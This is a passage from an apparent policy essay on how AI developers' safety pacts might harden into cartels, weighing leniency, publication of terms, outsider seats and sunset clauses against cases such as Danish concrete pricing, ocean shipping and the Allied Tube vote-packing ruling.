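| Market design | Sealed bids, less price information, help for entrants | Single encounters, delayed information, changing identities | Makes it harder to sustain |
| Governance | Independent monitors, staff rotation | Separate overseers, staged release, shutdown powers | Depends on who appoints the overseers |

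Leniency has a good record among firms. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the European truck cartel, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, the manufacturer that revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

Idowu and colleagues describe a version for pricing software, which Banerjee proposed in 2023. A platform promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. Retaliation then no longer hurts the first seller, so every seller wants to cut first. Prices fall at once, and in theory the platform never pays anything.

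The same rule would restart a race. A and B hold back because each expects the other to retaliate if it doesn't, so a guarantee against retaliation would encourage both to press on. Several of the market-design measures have the same drawback, because changing identities, delayed information and single encounters stop rivals from recognising and punishing a cheat, whether it has cut its prices or skipped a safety test.

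Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation the "boundary problem". They suggest that regulators may need a separate baseline of competitive behaviour for each field. This is reasonable for prices, but in a race the competitive baseline is the race itself, so a detector of departures from it would flag every successful agreement to slow down. For races, the regulator needs a baseline for harm to outsiders instead.

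The detector may also mistake similarity for coordination. Agents with the same training data can behave alike without communicating, as the evidence on AI agents in pricing games suggests. A sanctioned agent can also return as a slightly altered copy with a clean record. Such copies are a less serious problem for a pact among a few large developers, because the regulator can sanction the company instead of the software.

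### Who plays the principal?

In Che and Kim's example, the buyer writes the rules and gains from them. When the members of a pact write its rules, nobody writes them in the outsiders' interest. The members may use the same theory to stop each other from cheating, and a pact that is perfectly collusion-proof among its members can still be a cartel against everyone else.

A brief aside by Laffont and Martimort shows how weak an outsider's position can be. The two agents in their model want a public project but don't care what it costs the budget. Laffont and Martimort note that one could add a third person who pays the rest of the bill, and the two agents would then be colluding against that person. Everyone knows how much the project is worth to the third person, so the rules can make that person pay the full amount. Agents in these models earn something extra because they have secrets that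 the principal needs, and outsiders have no such secrets.

Che and Kim's mechanism protects agents outside a colluding ring because those agents might otherwise lie or refuse to take part, which would hurt the principal. Bystanders to a catastrophe can't refuse to take part, so a selfish principal would not have this reason to protect them.

States and courts can act as the principal for outsiders, and to some extent they already do. The European Commission's leniency policy broke the AdBlue cartel, though the people who breathed the exhaust were not party to the cartel. A legislature can set a pact's basic terms, a regulator can pay auditors for damaging evidence, and a court can strike out terms that harm people who never signed.

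However, a state may not be the kind of principal that the theorems assume. Che and Kim's strongest guarantee covers a principal that cares only about its own payoff. They claim only a weaker kind of protection for a government agency that also values the firms' profits, and an agency that wants its country's AI companies to lead the world surely does.

The industry can also capture the regulator. Tirole's model applies here too, with the public as the principal and the regulator as the supervisor. Suppose a weak rule is worth 1,000 to the industry, and 90% of the value of any favour is lost because it has to reach the official through job offers and speaking fees. The official could still gain 100. A government would have to pay the official at least 100 for resisting, but civil services don't normally pay officials for each favour they turn down.

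A reward would not prevent capture that involves no bribe. Idowu and colleagues describe "cognitive capture", in which regulators who work with an industry for years unwittingly adopt its way of thinking. Agencies respond by rotating their staff. This would be difficult in AI safety, where few people outside the companies understand the most advanced models, and many of those who do may hope to work for those companies.

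A government could avoid some of this work by letting a leading developer or an industry body arrange the details with the others, but that would rarely make collusion easier to control. Che and Kim's results imply that collusion does not make such delegation easier to justify when agents' private information is unrelated. Delegation generally does as well as direct contracts only if the government can see what each company contributes and the lead company accepts its own terms before it hears from the others. Laffont and Martimort are more favourable to delegation when the government has to offer everyone the same contract, because putting one agent in charge treats the agents differently.

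Courts are harder to capture than agencies, since judges hear from both sides and don't deal with the same companies every week. But they see only the cases that someone brings, and they can't easily offer auditors rewards or redesign a market. Splitting the job between an agency and a court, with public-interest groups watching both, would at least force an industry to win over more than one body.

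Under the White House Accord, each company chooses its own auditor, which puts the companies much closer to the principal's position. In the example of the unsafe run, the laboratory would decide how much to pay the auditor for exposing it. If the members of a pact are governments, they have no regulator above them, not even a captured one.

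## Does publishing the agreement keep it honest?

Publishing an agreement's text helps keep it honest if someone it could harm reads it and has the power to object. But publishing members' prices can make collusion easier, because rivals see the prices too.

A pact's members can disclose its text, whether each of them is complying, and their dealings with customers, such as prices, discounts and delivery dates.

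| What members disclose | What outsiders gain | What a cartel gains |
|---|---|---|
| The text | A chance to object or sue | Almost nothing, since members already know it |
| Compliance | Evidence that the promise is real | Proof that rivals are holding back, if the term limits output |
| Dealings with customers | A way to compare offers | A way to spot secret discounts and retaliate |

The table suggests publishing the agreement's terms but keeping the parties' dealings private. It is harder to decide whether to publish information about compliance, because the same information that reassures outsiders can also help a cartel.

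### Registering treaties

If outsiders can read a pact, they can object to a term before it hurts them, and a court can strike it out. Side deals also become harder to explain away, because once members have declared a published text complete, a private letter that adds to it is evidence that they were hiding something.

States have tried to get these benefits since the First World War. Article 18 of the Covenant of the League of Nations required members to register every new treaty with the League, which would publish it. No treaty would be "binding until so registered". *The Survival of the Secret Treaty* (Donaldson, 2017) traces this provision to President Woodrow Wilson.

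In 1920 France and Belgium got around the registration requirement by registering the letters in which they approved a military agreement, but apparently not the agreement itself, as a British minister told Parliament two years later (Hansard, 1922). Asked about a French pact with Poland, he called it "a political agreement with a military clause". By 1930 the British government held that a secret addition to a registered treaty between two states would not bind them if either disputed it (Hansard, 1930), which protects outsiders only if the two states disagree.

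The secrecy also hurt the parties. In 1929 a Dutch newspaper printed what it presented as a secret Franco-Belgian treaty, alarming many people in the Netherlands and Germany. The Spectator's *The Alleged Secret Treaty* (1929) dismissed it as a slightly altered version of the 1920 agreement, but readers had no official text to compare it with.

Hudson (1934), in *Legal Effect of Unregistered Treaties in Practice*, found only two disputes in which anyone had raised the League's sanction for non-registration. In one, it helped a government escape a treaty that had been in print for ten years. Five Central American republics had agreed in 1923 not to recognise governments that seized power. General Martínez took over El Salvador in a coup in 1931, and two years later its National Assembly declared the treaty non-existent because nobody had registered it. Hudson also noted that the international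 court of the time had never refused to apply a treaty because it was unregistered.

The United Nations kept the duty to register but weakened the sanction. Under Article 102 of its Charter, no party to an unregistered treaty may invoke it before a UN body, including the International Court of Justice. Azaria's *Secret Treaties in International Law and the Faith of States* explains that the treaty stays valid. A state that suffers a breach can still retaliate by suspending its own obligations, or sue in a tribunal outside the UN.

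A similar sanction for companies would hurt race-ending agreements more than cartels. A cartel already can't use the courts to enforce its agreement, so it would lose nothing by leaving it unregistered. The sanction would be more useful if it also covered private enforcement. A regulator could allow an escrow agent or AI arbitrator to act only on the registered text, and fine any that enforced something else.

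### Danish concrete

In the early 1990s, Danish sellers of ready-mixed concrete posted high list prices and gave customers large confidential discounts. The Competition Council, Denmark's antitrust authority, wanted to help builders shop around. In October 1993 it decided to collect and publish the invoice prices that each of 18 plants in three regions charged for two grades of concrete.

Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that average prices for those grades then rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was only 1–2%. Around Aarhus, Denmark, prices rose by 20–25% between April and July 1994, soon after the council published its first figures. Plants there had charged up to 30% above or below the local average, but the gap shrank to 2–4%, and the largest discounts disappeared.

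Albaek and colleagues think that publication weakened competition. A seller has less reason to offer a secret discount if its rivals will soon read about it and match it. Higher demand doesn't explain the price rise. Construction was recovering from a recession, and concrete output in 1994 was almost 20% higher than in 1993, but it was still below its 1991 level. Even in 1987, when output was more than 50% higher than in 1994, the industry used only about 41% of its production capacity and 62% of its delivery capacity. Costs don't explain the rise either, because wages and energy prices hardly moved and cement became cheaper.

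The study lacks a proper comparison because the council refused to share its data from before 1994, and Albaek and colleagues had no figures from regions where it published nothing. But the differences between the three regions fit their explanation. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the council covered only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where plants were too far apart to compete much. The council stopped publishing in 1996, after noting that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by rising.

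The sellers' trade association could not easily have provided the same service, because a member that gave secret discounts would have had reason to lie about them. The council's figures came from invoices, so sellers could trust them. An AI auditor that checked developers' contracts with customers and circulated the results could help the developers collude in the same way.

### Secret contracts in ocean shipping

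American shipping law moved in the other direction, from published contract rates to private ones. Ocean carriers have an antitrust exemption that lets them discuss rates, but they must file their agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission, which has 45 days to review them. Before 1999, groups of carriers called conferences set common rates and could forbid members from signing their own contracts with customers. The law at that time required carriers to publish the rates in their contracts and offer the same terms to similar customers for 30 days. A carrier that gave one customer a discount therefore revealed it to its rivals and might have to extend it to other customers.

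The Ocean Shipping Reform Act of 1998, which took effect in May 1999, made contract rates confidential and ended the duty to offer other shippers the same terms. Conferences could no longer stop members from signing their own contracts or make them disclose the details. The Federal Maritime Commission's *The Impact of the Ocean Shipping Reform Act of 1998* (2001) counted 35 conferences in 1998 and 19 in June 2001. The main North Atlantic conference signed 596 joint contracts in 1998 and 3 in 2000. In a sample of 1,000 contracts from across the industry, 98% were with individual carriers.

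It is hard to say how much of this was due to confidentiality. At the same time, carriers gained the right to sign contracts on their own, and on some routes new competitors and extra ships were already pushing rates down. The European Commission had also forbidden members of the North Atlantic conference to discuss their individual contracts with each other.

Carriers also kept talking about prices. They moved to "discussion agreements", which set voluntary guidelines for rates. Members of the two main South American agreements carried at least 90% of the trade in each direction. On the east coast, they seem to have kept to their guidelines most of the time in 2000 and early 2001. Elsewhere, the guidelines often failed when there were too many ships for the cargo.

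Customers complained that carriers were sharing contract rates at their meetings. Some confidentiality clauses allowed this if the carrier didn't name the customer. Such sharing is worse than publishing the rates, because carriers can police each other while customers can't compare offers. A pact that keeps dealings confidential should therefore hide them above all from the members' rivals. A regulator can still see them, as when American carriers file their contracts confidentially with the Commission.

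The same rules should apply to everyone in the market. Companies that sold space on other firms' ships still had to publish their rates after 1999, and complained that this put them at a disadvantage against the carriers.

### Cartels on a public register

A cartel can remain a cartel after making its existence public. The *Export Trade Act* of 1918, usually called the Webb–Pomerene Act, exempts associations of American exporters from the Sherman Act, provided they do not restrain trade within the United States, restrain a domestic competitor's exports or artificially change American prices. *The Causes and Consequences of Webb-Pomerene Associations* (1993) recounts that in 1924 the FTC told silver producers such associations could fix export prices and divide orders among their members.

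The associations register with the FTC, and the FTC's *Webb-Pomerene Act Filings* named them publicly. A foreign buyer could look up who was allowed to fix the prices it paid, but the Act gave it no protection. If an association breaks the law, the FTC can recommend changes and then refer the matter to the Attorney General, but overcharging foreigners is not in itself a violation. The register could at least help foreign competition authorities decide what to investigate.

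Registration also did not reveal everything the associations did. In *United States v. United States Alkali Export Ass'n* (S.D.N.Y. 1949), the government accused two associations of alkali producers of joining a wider conspiracy that had set quotas, kept foreign producers out of the American market and propped up prices at home. The court ruled against the associations five years after the government sued.

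### Applying the rule to AI developers

Under the rule, AI developers that formed a safety pact would publish the test a model must pass, who runs it, the penalty for skipping it and any exceptions. They would not tell each other their discounts for business customers, contracts for computing power or launch plans. This would protect competition for large customers better than competition for ordinary subscribers, because developers already post their subscription prices online.

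Some terms of an agreement also reveal competitors' plans to each other. If developers publicly promise not to release a new model before 1 March, outsiders learn what the pact requires, and the developers learn when to expect competition. As with verification, a condition such as passing the danger test reveals less than a date.

Members can also leave the important part unwritten. Suppose a pact requires "adequate" testing, and its members all understand this to mean six months. A court wouldn't find that understanding in the text, and if every developer then takes about six months, outsiders can't easily tell whether they agreed to do so or just share a habit. The pact could define adequate testing and forbid the evaluator to apply unpublished criteria, but skilled drafting can defeat such rules. *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers* describes how government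 lawyers urged their clients to register treaties, then drafted and interpreted texts in ways that allowed secrecy where the clients wanted it.

Publishing an agreement can also be expensive for its members, because plaintiffs may use the text as evidence. The subscribers in *Buist v. Anthropic* used executives' public statements this way. Suppose an agreement costs customers 20, so treble damages would be 60. If members publish it, customers are certain to sue and have a one-in-three chance of winning, so expected damages are 20. If members hide it, customers have a one-in-ten chance of discovering it but are then certain to win, so expected damages are 6.

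Members who care only about the legal bill will hide the pact. Limiting damages for published terms to the actual loss would cut the expected cost of publishing to about 6.7, still more than the expected cost of hiding, which is 6. If courts also added a fine of 20 for concealment, the expected cost of hiding would rise to 8 and publishing would be cheaper. These numbers are invented, but a modest reward for openness is unlikely to be enough when most secret pacts go undetected. The reward should also depend on a regulator's review, or a cartel could claim it by publishing its price list.

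### The unpublished American testing framework

Some parts of a safety agreement should stay secret. Developers can train their models to pass a danger test if it is public, and a detailed account of what a model can do may help attackers. Azaria adds that publishing some agreements between states could undermine peace.

The American government has withheld much more than this. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before release. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Leading AI companies discussed the framework at the White House the next day. A source said only a handful of companies attended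 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, though Nolan's source said neither term had a clear definition. Developers can give the government such a model up to 30 days before release. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The government has not named the "trusted partners" that get early access to the most powerful models.

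Smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Some open-weight developers don't know whether they could submit a model. Being excluded could also help them, because they would face fewer obstacles than the leading companies. But they can't plan for either outcome without seeing the agreement's text, while their largest competitors have heard at least some of it from the officials in charge.

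Outsiders may also have lost access to test results. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes reports that the administration told the federal body that evaluates advanced models to stop publishing its findings on what the models can do.

On 3 September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the framework. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration refused in early November to produce key documents, despite a September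 agreement with the nonprofit.

The government could publish most of the rules without publishing the tests. Developers need to know which models the framework covers, who decides, which companies get early access and how to appeal. Officials might reasonably keep an exact threshold secret because it would reveal to adversaries which abilities worry them most, but that doesn't justify hiding the list of partners or the appeals process. For the parts that stay secret, the government could publish a cryptographic commitment, like the one FlashProve uses to fix a model. A judge with access to the secret text could then check that officials had not rewritten it to favour one company.

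## Do seats for outsiders prevent bargains at their expense?

Seats for outsiders can prevent bargains at their expense if each seat holder can block a bad term or challenge it in court without the members' help. A minority of votes protects them much less, because the members of a cartel can outvote everyone else whenever they agree. Even a powerful seat can fail if its holder profits from a bargain that hurts people who have no seat.

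### Adding a third player

*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) makes the best-known case for giving outsiders a seat. It proposes this arrangement, also called tripartism, as a remedy for regulatory capture. A regulator who deals with the same few companies for years learns when to trust them and can overlook trivial breaches, but long acquaintance makes it easier to trade favours and bribes. Rotating inspectors makes corruption harder but breaks up useful working relationships. Tripartism keeps those relationships and has an outsider watch them.

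In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose giving a public-interest group three powers. The group and its members would see all the information the regulator has. The group would have a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the company. It could sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator, so a breach that the regulator ignores may still reach court. In a factory, for example, an elected safety representative would accompany the government inspector, receive the inspection report and be able to prosecute if the inspector didn't.

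Outsiders' power to go to court does the most to make capture expensive. Suppose a lax rule is worth 12 to a company, and winning over the regulator costs 5. If one watching group can sue and also costs 5 to win over, the company pays 10 and still gains 2. With two such groups it would have to pay 15, which is more than the rule is worth. Some campaigners can't be bought, and Ayres and Braithwaite give the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader as an example. If even one group holds out, the company has wasted whatever it spent on the others.

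This arithmetic assumes that any single group can act alone. If five groups sit on a committee that decides by majority, the company needs to win over only three of them. The arithmetic also assumes that the company has to win over each group separately, which may not be true if the groups all depend on the same donor or their members hope for jobs at the same firm.

### Who watches the group?

The company might capture the public-interest group too. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the group's seat contestable, an idea they adapt from economics. A firm with no competitors may still keep its prices low if a newcomer could easily enter its market. Similarly, a group that sides with the company against the public should fear that a rival group will take its seat or its own members will replace its leaders. Most people can ignore the details as long as a few read the reports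 and warn the rest.

*Tripartism* gives an example from the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, which one of the paper's two authors had run. The federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew that a consumer representative might turn up later.

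The economic theory of contestable markets has a mixed record. *Tripartism* acknowledges that several studies rejected it for American airline routes, which some economists had thought a good example. Seats at AI safety talks would probably be even harder to contest, because few groups have the necessary expertise.

Companies have the opposite worry, that campaigners will be too zealous. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding campaigners makes them more zealous. A group that can't tell whether a company is cooperating does best to assume it isn't, and one that rarely gets a hearing will demand everything at once. A study of 34 American states did find that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved, but it measured involvement by the number of complaints, which bad enforcement may itself cause.

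A demanding group can also bring the outcome closer to what the law requires. Suppose the law requires 100 hours of testing, the company wants 60, and the regulator agrees to split the difference at 80. If a group joins and asks for 130, and the three settle on the average of 60, 100 and 130, the result is about 97. The group would have to ask for more than 200 hours to leave the result further from 100 than it was without the group.

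Another critique, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Ayres and Braithwaite do accept that no objective test separates public from private interests, and they would let flour millers challenge a deal that kept wheat prices high. This is sensible, but the millers would have no reason to object to high flour prices.

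### What a seat lets its holder do

| Power | What the holder can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Read documents, ask questions and warn others | Members can ignore the warning |
| Vote | Tip the balance when members disagree | United members can outvote a minority |
| Veto | Block a term before it takes effect | The holder can block a good pact or sell its consent |
| Right to sue | Challenge a term without anyone's permission | Lawsuits are slow and expensive |

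Suppose six companies and three outsiders govern a pact by majority vote. The outsiders need at least two companies to side with them to win a vote. Their votes can therefore help settle an honest disagreement about safety, but they offer little protection against a cartel that all six companies want.

A veto would work much better in the example of rivals A and B, and no court would need to estimate the harm. A faithful representative of the outsiders would approve the agreement in the safety case, where holding back spares them a loss of 10, and reject it in the price case, where holding back causes them a loss of 10.

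But representatives rarely bear the whole loss. If this one bears 1% of it, the representative loses only 0.1 by approving the price agreement. A and B gain 4 between them, so they could offer 0.2 for the representative's consent and keep nearly all their profit. An unscrupulous representative could also demand a payment for approving the safety agreement.

### What minority seats have achieved

Since the 1990s, companies and campaigners have set up many voluntary bodies, such as the Forest Stewardship Council, to write standards together. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 of these "multi-stakeholder initiatives". Almost all had both industry and civil society on their governing bodies, but only 13% included people directly affected by the companies' conduct, such as farm workers. Those people never held a majority.

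MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives were useful for learning and building trust but had failed to protect human rights. Campaigners usually needed companies' support to pass a reform. They also had less money, had to agree among themselves first, and could run out of resources while opponents delayed. Only one of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date.

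We can't tell from the review how companies would have behaved without these bodies. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on the people they were supposed to protect. MSI Integrity sees more promise in schemes that workers design themselves, with standards they can legally enforce, although it says the effectiveness of private governance needs more study.

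The evidence on worker seats in German companies is more rigorous because of a change in the law. Germany used to require stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, which appoint and can dismiss the executives. It dropped this requirement for corporations founded after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees, but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared corporations founded up to two years before or after the cutoff.

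Corporations paid between 0.4% and 2.3% more if they had to have worker directors, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The study ruled out an effect above about 4%. It also found no sign that worker directors discouraged investment, although some economists had predicted they would.

Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, report similarly modest effects in Finland and France. They think one reason is that shareholders can almost always outvote the workers. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half the supervisory board, but the shareholders' side can break a tie. Many European workers also already have an informal say, so formal seats add less.

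These results should reassure companies that fear outsiders would paralyse a safety body, but they are less encouraging for outsiders who expect a third of the votes to change much. They also don't show whether worker directors protect customers, and workers may benefit from high prices too. An earlier draft by Jäger and colleagues reported that worker seats reduced outsourcing, though the abstract of the later version doesn't mention this. If that finding holds, the directors may have been protecting their colleagues' jobs at the expense of workers elsewhere.

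### How steel makers packed a safety vote

Even a body with many outsiders can fall under an industry's control. The National Fire Protection Association is a private American organisation whose members include firefighters, insurers, doctors, unions and officials as well as manufacturers. Many state and local governments adopt its electrical code as law. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, but not plastic conduit. An expert panel approved a proposal to add plastic conduit, and the proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

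Steel makers agreed at trade association meetings to bring as many voters as possible, according to the appeals court's ruling in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*. They recruited 230, including a sales director's wife, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal they opposed lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it as instructed, it would have won by 390 to 164 without them.

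The steel makers spent just over $100,000, or roughly $435 a vote. Contestable seats are vulnerable to such spending because open membership admits an industry's recruits as easily as new watchdogs. A safety body should therefore fix each group's share of the votes in advance and deny a vote to anyone who joins after it publishes the agenda.

The association's board rejected an appeal on the grounds that the steel makers had circumvented its rules but not broken them. A jury later found that they had subverted the process, and awarded the plastic maker $3.8 million before trebling. The jury also found that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. This belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic might release toxic fumes in a tall building. The association accepted plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings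 in 1987.

Allied claimed the protection that American law gives to joint lobbying, because governments would probably adopt the code. The Supreme Court rejected this claim by seven votes to two because Allied had helped to make the decision, not just tried to persuade an independent body. Following the association's rules was no defence either, because those rules had to include safeguards against members with a financial interest in the result.

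So AI companies that write joint safety standards can't count on antitrust immunity just because a government may later adopt those standards. Justice White warned in his dissent that the ruling exposed people who help write safety codes to antitrust suits. The threat of a suit could make honest experts less willing to take part, but without it, packing a vote would be a cheap way to keep out a competitor.

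### When an outsider joins the bargain

A group that gets a seat may use it against people still outside. In *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a claim that the miners' union and large coal companies had conspired to drive small ones out of business.

The owners of a small mining company alleged that the union and the large operators saw overproduction as the industry's main problem and agreed to solve it by eliminating small mines. The union would stop resisting machines that replaced miners. It would also demand the same wages and welfare payments from every operator, whether or not the operator could afford them. In return, wages would rise as the mines became more productive.

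A large mine and its miners could both gain from a raise. Suppose a large, mechanised mine needs one hour of labour per ton of coal and a small mine needs three. A raise of $1 an hour adds $1 a ton to the large mine's costs and $3 a ton to the small mine's. If small mines close and the price of coal rises by $2 a ton, the large mine earns an extra $1 a ton and its miners are better paid. Coal buyers, small operators and the miners who lose their jobs are all worse off.

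Those miners may have included many of the union's own members. The appeals court's ruling in *Pennington v. United Mine Workers of America* records an allegation that the arrangement had cut membership from 500,000 to 150,000.

A jury awarded the owners $90,000 before trebling, but the Supreme Court sent the case back because the trial judge had allowed the jury to treat joint lobbying as illegal. The Court did not say whether the evidence was sufficient to prove a conspiracy. It did say that a union acting on its own may demand the same wage from every employer, even if some can't pay, but loses its antitrust exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose that wage on others.

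A similar rule would suit a safety pact. A public-interest group should be free to demand the same test from every developer, but it shouldn't promise the leading companies that it will get the test imposed on their smaller rivals. A $20 million test takes 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion a year, and half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. The leading companies might gladly fund a group that campaigned for such a test, and the group might sincerely believe in the test.

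### Who would sit in an AI pact?

The main plans of 2026 would mostly make outsiders observers. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would have no vote or veto, and they might not notice a bargain over prices because their job is to check safety practices. The main provisions of his plan and the White House Accord don't reserve a seat for users or smaller developers.

| Possible seat holder | What it might notice | What might win it over |
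|---|---|---|
| Users | Higher prices and delayed products | Discounts for large customers |
| AI company workers | Skipped tests and understated risks | A share of the extra profit |
| Smaller developers | Rules that only leaders can afford | An exemption for themselves |
| Other countries | Terms that keep them behind | Cheap access to models |
| A spokesperson for future people | Risks that take decades to appear | Prestige or a later job |

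The choice of seat holders could decide the outcome. In the earlier example, a pause averted harm of 50 but left users worse off by 15 and a would-be entrant by 10. Users with a veto might block it, although outsiders as a whole would gain 25. If only people who feared an accident had seats, they might approve a pause that caused the same losses but averted harm of just 20, which would leave outsiders 5 worse off overall.

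It therefore seems better to seat groups that would gain from a pause alongside groups that would lose, and to let a public body decide after hearing from them. Each group could still have the right to sue, which is safer than a veto because a judge can reject a bad objection.

The members shouldn't choose who holds the seats, because they would prefer agreeable outsiders, and a captured regulator might too. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency has negotiated some standards jointly with companies and campaigners, and critics called the process a "closed shop". *Tripartism* describes two alternatives. Political parties could say in their election platforms which groups they would seat, or every citizen could receive a voucher to give to a group, with seats going to the groups that collect the most.

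Neither method gives foreigners a say, though their governments could appoint delegates. Future people can't choose or remove a representative, so nobody has real authority to contest their seat on their behalf. A public official who had to publish reasons for each decision may be the best available substitute.

The full information promised under tripartism could reveal competitors' launch plans to smaller developers, so these developers should see the draft rules but not their rivals' files. Representatives with no commercial stake could read the files in confidence, but the members they represent would find it harder to judge whether they had used the information well.

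### Money, expertise and AI advisers

Ayres and Braithwaite warn that tripartism will not work if the weaker party has no source of power or information. They want governments to pay for technical and legal help, which would be expensive in AI. Karpf points to advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000. He expects that evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply to join them. Matching the company's salaries would help. A public body could collect a compulsory fee from all the members and distribute it, so that companies don't pay their own evaluators.

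AI advisers could make a seat much less work to use. The Australian consumer federation had to ration its committee seats because it lacked resources, but an AI system could read every draft and set of minutes and flag the few that need a person's attention. It could also explain technical proposals in plain language to a union or a small country's delegate.

However, the leading developers would probably have better advisers, including models they had not released, and they might supply the outsiders' advisers too. Suppose the members' model can hide loopholes in a draft, and an outsider's adviser finds each one 60% of the time. Five groups whose advisers make unrelated mistakes would all miss a given loophole only about 1% of the time. If all five used the same adviser and it made the same mistakes for each group, they would all miss the loophole 40% of the time. Outsiders should therefore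 use models from several suppliers, preferably including some suppliers outside the pact.

Members could also be required to give outsiders the same models they use in the negotiations, running on computers the members can't monitor. That would narrow the gap, but it would be hard to prove that a developer hadn't kept a stronger model for itself. A simpler protection comes from contract law, where courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. If judges interpreted ambiguous terms in a pact against its members, the members would gain less from clever drafting.

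## Do expiry dates stop a pact from hardening into a cartel?

Expiry dates help stop a pact from becoming a cartel if someone outside the pact decides whether to renew it and can bear the consequences of refusing. If the members decide, they will probably keep the terms that profit them, and every renewal date gives them a chance to threaten each other.

The basic case for a sunset clause is that a restriction can outlive its purpose. Suppose a pause harms outsiders by 25 a year through higher prices, lost innovation and blocked entry. It also averts harm of 50 in its first year, but this benefit halves each year as researchers learn to make the models safe. On net, outsiders gain 25 in the first year, break even in the second, and lose 12.5 in the third and 18.75 in the fourth. After four years they are worse off than if the developers had never paused. Members who earn an extra 12 a year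 from the pause have little incentive to point this out.

A sunset clause also shifts the burden of proof from critics, who would otherwise have to show that the pact has become harmful, to members, who have to show that it is still needed. This seems fair because the members know most about their own models. But the shift is an advantage only if renewing a useless pact is a worse mistake than ending a useful one. When the danger is a catastrophe, ending a useful pact may be the worse mistake.

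### Dates, triggers and talks

An agreement can end a restraint on a fixed date, when a stated event occurs, or when the members negotiate new terms.

| Clause | What ends the restraint | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The calendar, unless someone renews | Whoever has the power to renew | The danger may still be there |
| Trigger | An event, such as a model passing a danger test | Whoever confirms the event | The event may never happen |
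| Scheduled renegotiation | A new agreement | Usually the members | Members may keep terms that suit only them |

Felstead notes Anthropic's argument that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A trigger such as the safety thresholds in Alaga and Schuett's scheme follows the danger more closely than a date does, but members may choose a test that no model can pass. A pact could therefore use both, ending the restraint when a model passes the test or after two years, whichever comes first, unless a public body extends it.

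Much depends on what happens if scheduled talks fail. *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (Du Preez, 2026) describes two rules that diplomats considered for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a "red light", the treaty would end after each period unless a majority voted to continue it. Under a "green light", it would continue unless a majority voted to end it. An even split would therefore end the treaty only under the red light.

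### Does a known end date ruin cooperation?

A binding contract can sustain a pact through a known sunset date. Cooperation that relies on retaliation unravels when the last round is known, but with the deposits of 4 from the escrow example, holding back is the better choice in every round, including the last. The deposits have to stay in escrow after the pact ends, because an evaluator may only then discover a breach from the final month.

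A trigger also helps, because nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that reasoning backward from the end no longer works without a last period. Suppose that after each round, the event has a 10% chance of occurring and ending the restraint. If the next round would otherwise be worth 0.6 of this one, it is now worth 0.54, which is still above the 0.5 that A and B need.

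Cartels can survive an end date. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, designed a pricing game with two periods. In the first, two sellers earn 60 each if both charge a high price, but one that undercuts the other earns 114. In the second, they can settle on any of three stable outcomes, worth 120, 90 or 30 to each. If they choose the best outcome after both charge the high price and the worst after one undercuts, the undercutting seller gains 54 in the first period but loses 90 in the second. Companies whose safety pact expires will usually still compete in the same market, so its expiry may not end any collusion that has developed around it.

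### The temptation to forgive

Renegotiation can weaken an agreement long before it expires. Suppose A cheats, and the agreement calls for B to retaliate by pressing on forever. Both would get 4 a round if B retaliates and 6 if B forgives, so A can propose forgiveness and B would gain by accepting. But if A expects to be forgiven, the threat of retaliation won't deter it from cheating.

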